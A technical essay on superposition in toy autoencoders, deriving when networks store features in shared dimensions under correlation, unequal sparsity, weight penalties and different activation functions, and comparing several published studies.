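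Two features that never occur together can share a dimension with no loss, whatever their importance. Features that always occur together should not be stored as a pair, because for I below 1 the pair has a higher loss than dropping the extra feature, and at I = 1 both options have four times the loss of the averaging solution.

Correlation also means that even very sparse data may not favour the pair. If the correlation between the two features' on-off states is r, then q/p = p + r(1 − p), which approaches r rather than zero as the features become rarer. At I = 0.1 the threshold for q/p is 0.18, so a correlation of 0.2 rules out the pair at every sparsity.

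When the two features are active at different rates, the relevant ratio is q/p₂, where p₂ is how often the extra feature is active. If the extra feature occurs only alongside a more important one, this ratio is 1, so storing it opposite that feature is never worthwhile, even if both are extremely rare.

Guo and colleagues compare a pair to a dropped feature in terms of the joint probability q, so their comparison already covers correlated features. They give the dropped feature its best bias. For equally important features uniform between 0 and 1, their condition becomes q/3 < p/3 − p²/4.

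They also tested correlation in networks with 10,000 features by making the number of active features vary more from one input to the next, while keeping its mean fixed. With a mean of 20, raising the variance from about 20 to 200 makes any two features active together about 45% more often. The networks then needed more hidden dimensions to represent every feature, the direction the two-feature formula predicts.

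### Features that differ in how often they are active

In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained networks with five features in two dimensions and gave each feature a different sparsity. Jain tried four combinations of sparsity and importance, with eight random starts for each. The networks stored at most four of the five features, and often about three.

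In answer to Jain's question, unequal sparsity does not always make the network drop a feature. The regular pentagon persists when the differences are moderate. In the earlier calculation at p = 0.05, two antipodal pairs had a lower loss than the pentagon only once one feature was about a third as active as the others.

Jain found it odd that, with equal importance, the networks left out the features that were active most often. A commenter suggested that the bias absorbs such features, and the exact losses support this for very dense ones. Take five features with activities 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Dropping a feature with activity pᵢ and using its best bias adds pᵢ/3 − pᵢ²/4 to the loss, and a pair adds pᵢpⱼ/3. Dropping the always-active feature adds only 1/12, because the bias supplies its mean, and the best pairing of the other four adds 0.133, for a total of 0.217. Dropping the rarest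 feature instead adds 0.057, but the total is 0.350 because the remaining pairs add 0.293, as the always-active feature interferes with its partner whenever the partner is active.

This explanation only works for features that are active on most inputs. If the five activities were ten times smaller, dropping the rarest feature would be best.

### A penalty on the weights

With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, and I up to 1, the pair has a lower loss than dropping the extra feature when

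λ < Ip/3 − p²(1 + I)/6

At equal importance this gives the two limits on p found earlier, which meet at λ = 1/12. Unequal importance adds another step, because the less important feature is dropped first as features become rarer. With I = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the best of the fixed candidates stores nothing when p is below 0.03, only the more important feature from 0.03 to 0.067, both features from 0.067 to 0.6, and only the more important feature again above 0.6.

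The fixed weights exaggerate how suddenly this happens. Suppose the network stores a single feature of weight 1 in the loss with squared length u. The part of the loss that depends on u is

p(1 − u)²/3 + λu

which is lowest at u = 1 − 3λ/(2p), or at u = 0 if that is negative. The feature's weight therefore grows continuously from zero, starting at p = 1.5λ. The fixed candidates put a jump at p = 3λ, where the best squared length is really one half.

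Free lengths also change the largest penalty the pair can withstand. At equal importance and without a bias, the pair with squared length s has the loss

2p/3 − (4pS/3 + p²/2 − 2λ)s + (2pS/3 + p²/6)s²

and the averaging solution with total squared length t has the loss

2p/3 − (2A − λ)t + At², with A = p/3 + p²/4

When B is positive, any loss of the form 2p/3 − Bs + Cs² has a minimum value of 2p/3 − B²/(4C), so the two are easy to compare. With λ = 0.01, the pair is best for p between about 0.016 and 0.54, whereas the fixed candidates gave a range of 0.03 to 0.97. Above λ ≈ 0.060, the averaging solution or an empty network is better than the pair at every sparsity.

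A factor of two may explain part of the mismatch between the theoretical and trained diagrams in *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*. The post defines the loss as the average of the two outputs' errors plus the penalty, but the code for the theoretical losses adds the errors without dividing by two. Averaging halves the errors but not the penalty, so the same λ has twice the relative effect, and the pair disappears at λ = 1/24 instead of 1/12.

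At λ = 0.05, for example, the summed loss favours the pair at equal importance for p between 0.18 and 0.82, but the averaged loss never does. If the training used the loss as defined in the post, the superposition region would disappear from the trained diagrams at half the penalty at which it disappears from the theoretical ones.

### Counting errors only on active features

The usual loss penalises nonzero outputs for inactive features. Without this penalty, the angles between columns hardly matter on sparse data. If only feature i is active, its own output is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, which is correct whenever the column Wᵢ has length 1. Interference affects only the other outputs, which no longer count towards the loss.

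Even W = [1, 1] then has zero one-active loss in a single dimension, with no ReLU and no bias. Both outputs equal x₁ + x₂. When both features are active, the first output is wrong by x₂ and the second by x₁, so the loss is

p²(1 + I)/3

Dropping the extra feature adds Ip/3 to the loss, as before, so storing both is better when p < I/(1 + I). This is half the ReLU network's threshold for the antipodal pair, but it applies to a linear network, where sharing a dimension never helps under the full loss. At equal importance, W = [1, 1] has a full loss of 2p/3, the same as storing nothing.

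The blog-post experiment mentioned in the first section used this effect to fit dozens of features into two dimensions. Each of its inputs had one target feature with a value up to 1, and the loss counted only the target's error. Each of the other 99 features was present with probability 0.95 and had a value of at most 0.1, so interference was weak but occurred on almost every input. If those values are uniform, each of these features has a mean of 0.0475 and a variance of about 0.00091. With 100 columns of length 1 spaced evenly around the circle and no bias, the average squared interference on the target would be about

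49 × 0.00091 + 0.0475² ≈ 0.047

Here 49 is the sum of the squared cosines between the target's column and the others, and the second term appears because those cosines add up to −1. Always outputting the target's mean would give a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

These networks solve an easier problem, because something outside the network has to know which output to read. For the input (0.8, 0), W = [1, 1] gives (0.8, 0.8), which does not show which feature was active. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R² over all inputs, including those where the feature is zero. By that measure, R² is negative for these outputs, because their average squared error is p/3 per feature, which is more than the feature's variance.

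### A network that squares its hidden values

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* derives its exact threshold for a different activation and a different task. The network has to compute a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², rather than reconstruct its input. The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network squares each of its m hidden values, then sums the squares and adds a bias. With more features than hidden values, it can't get every coefficient right.

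The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let k be the average of xᵢ⁴, which for such features is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare large values. With the best bias, the loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The interference term squares the overlap, so the overlap's sign makes no difference, and opposite directions are no better than identical ones. Sharing helps only if k is above 3.

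Two features in one dimension show where the 3 comes from. Let both coefficients be 1. Dropping one feature costs k − 1. If both have squared weight s, the loss is

2(k − 1)(1 − s)² + 4s²

which is lowest at s = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it equals 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is less than k − 1 exactly when k + 1 > 4.

Sparsity enters through k, the kurtosis of the active values divided by p. For active values that are uniform and symmetric around zero, k = 9/(5p), so sharing helps when p is below 0.6. If active values are always plus or minus the same number, sharing helps when p is below 1/3. If they follow a normal distribution, sharing helps at every p below 1.

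The limit of 0.6 is close to the bias-free ReLU network's threshold of 0.582, but this is a coincidence. The ReLU threshold comes from comparing against the averaging solution, which needs values with a positive mean.

The transition can also be continuous, whereas in the two-feature ReLU network it is a jump however sparse the data become. When k is above 3 and the extra feature has a coefficient V below 1, that feature's squared weight is zero until V exceeds 2/(k − 1), then grows continuously. When k is below 3, the network stores whichever feature has the larger coefficient, so the weights jump at V = 1.

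With p = 0.1 and uniform values, k is 18, so the quadratic network starts to store the extra feature at V ≈ 0.12. Dropping a feature with coefficient V adds V² times as much loss as dropping one with coefficient 1, so V² is the closest counterpart to the importance I. At this threshold, V² is about 0.014, compared with roughly 0.05 for the ReLU network without a bias.

"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" also trains its own model and the autoencoder from "Toy Models of Superposition" with three activations: a square, a ReLU and a GeLU (a smoothed ReLU). In its own model, with six features and three hidden dimensions, all three activations produced broadly the same pattern, with a jump on denser data and a gradual change on sparse data. The autoencoder had a large region where a feature took up almost exactly half a dimension, as in an antipodal pair. The task therefore seems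 to matter at least as much as the activation.

### Odd powers

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) keeps the reconstruction task and the tied weights but replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. The features are equally important, their active values are symmetric around zero, and the network has no bias.

They measure how far the best network's loss falls below that of a network that outputs nothing. Without superposition, this gain is of order pm. With an activation tᵃ, where a is odd, and more than mᵃ features, superposition can raise the gain to order pmᵃ once p is below about m⁻ᵃ. For a cubic activation and ten hidden dimensions, the gain increases by a factor on the order of 100 when each feature is active in fewer than about one in a thousand inputs. They prove this only for sufficiently large m,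 and the bounds contain unspecified constants, so the theorem doesn't give a sparsity at which one solution overtakes another.

With a cube, the smallest model behaves quite differently from the ReLU network. Take two features in one dimension, with active values uniform between −1 and 1. Write T = w₁⁶ + w₂⁶ and Q = w₁⁴w₂² + w₁²w₂⁴. Expanding the cubes and averaging gives a gain of

p(2T/5 − T²/7) + p²Q(2/3 − T)

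Dropping one feature makes Q zero, and the best gain is then 0.28p, at T = 1.4. For a given T, the gain is linear in Q, so it is highest either at Q = 0 or at the largest possible value, Q = T, where the weights have equal size. In the second case the best gain is

p(2/5 + 2p/3)²/(4(1/7 + p))

which is below 0.28p for every p from just above 0 to 1. Dropping a feature is therefore the best solution at every sparsity. The cube keeps the sign of its input, so it leaves negative interference in place where a ReLU would remove it, and the antipodal pair loses its advantage.

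Sharing becomes useful with two hidden dimensions. A cube shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.125. On very sparse data, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's leading-order formula makes the gain proportional to

2 Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁶ − Σᵢ,ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)⁶

after a rescaling of the weights. Two dedicated dimensions give 2. Three features on lines 60° apart give 2.91 at their best length, and four on lines 45° apart give 3.2. The four features here crowd together at angles that the ReLU network avoids, since it would put them in a square.

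### From two features to ten thousand

In the smallest models, the number of stored features can change only in large steps. A two-feature network stores one feature or both, and a pentagon that collapses into two pairs loses a fifth of its features at once.

Guo and colleagues trained the same tied ReLU model, with a bias, on 10,000 independent and equally important features, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In one set of runs, with 50 features active on average, narrow networks represented only some of the features. The represented fraction rose continuously with width and reached 1 by 350 dimensions. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition, though it becomes sharp only in the limit of infinitely many features.

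Individual features still fall into two groups below that width, even though they all have the same statistics. Some columns have lengths of order 1 and the rest have lengths close to zero. The curve for the whole network can be smooth even if each feature is stored or dropped abruptly, because a single feature changes the represented fraction by only 0.01%.
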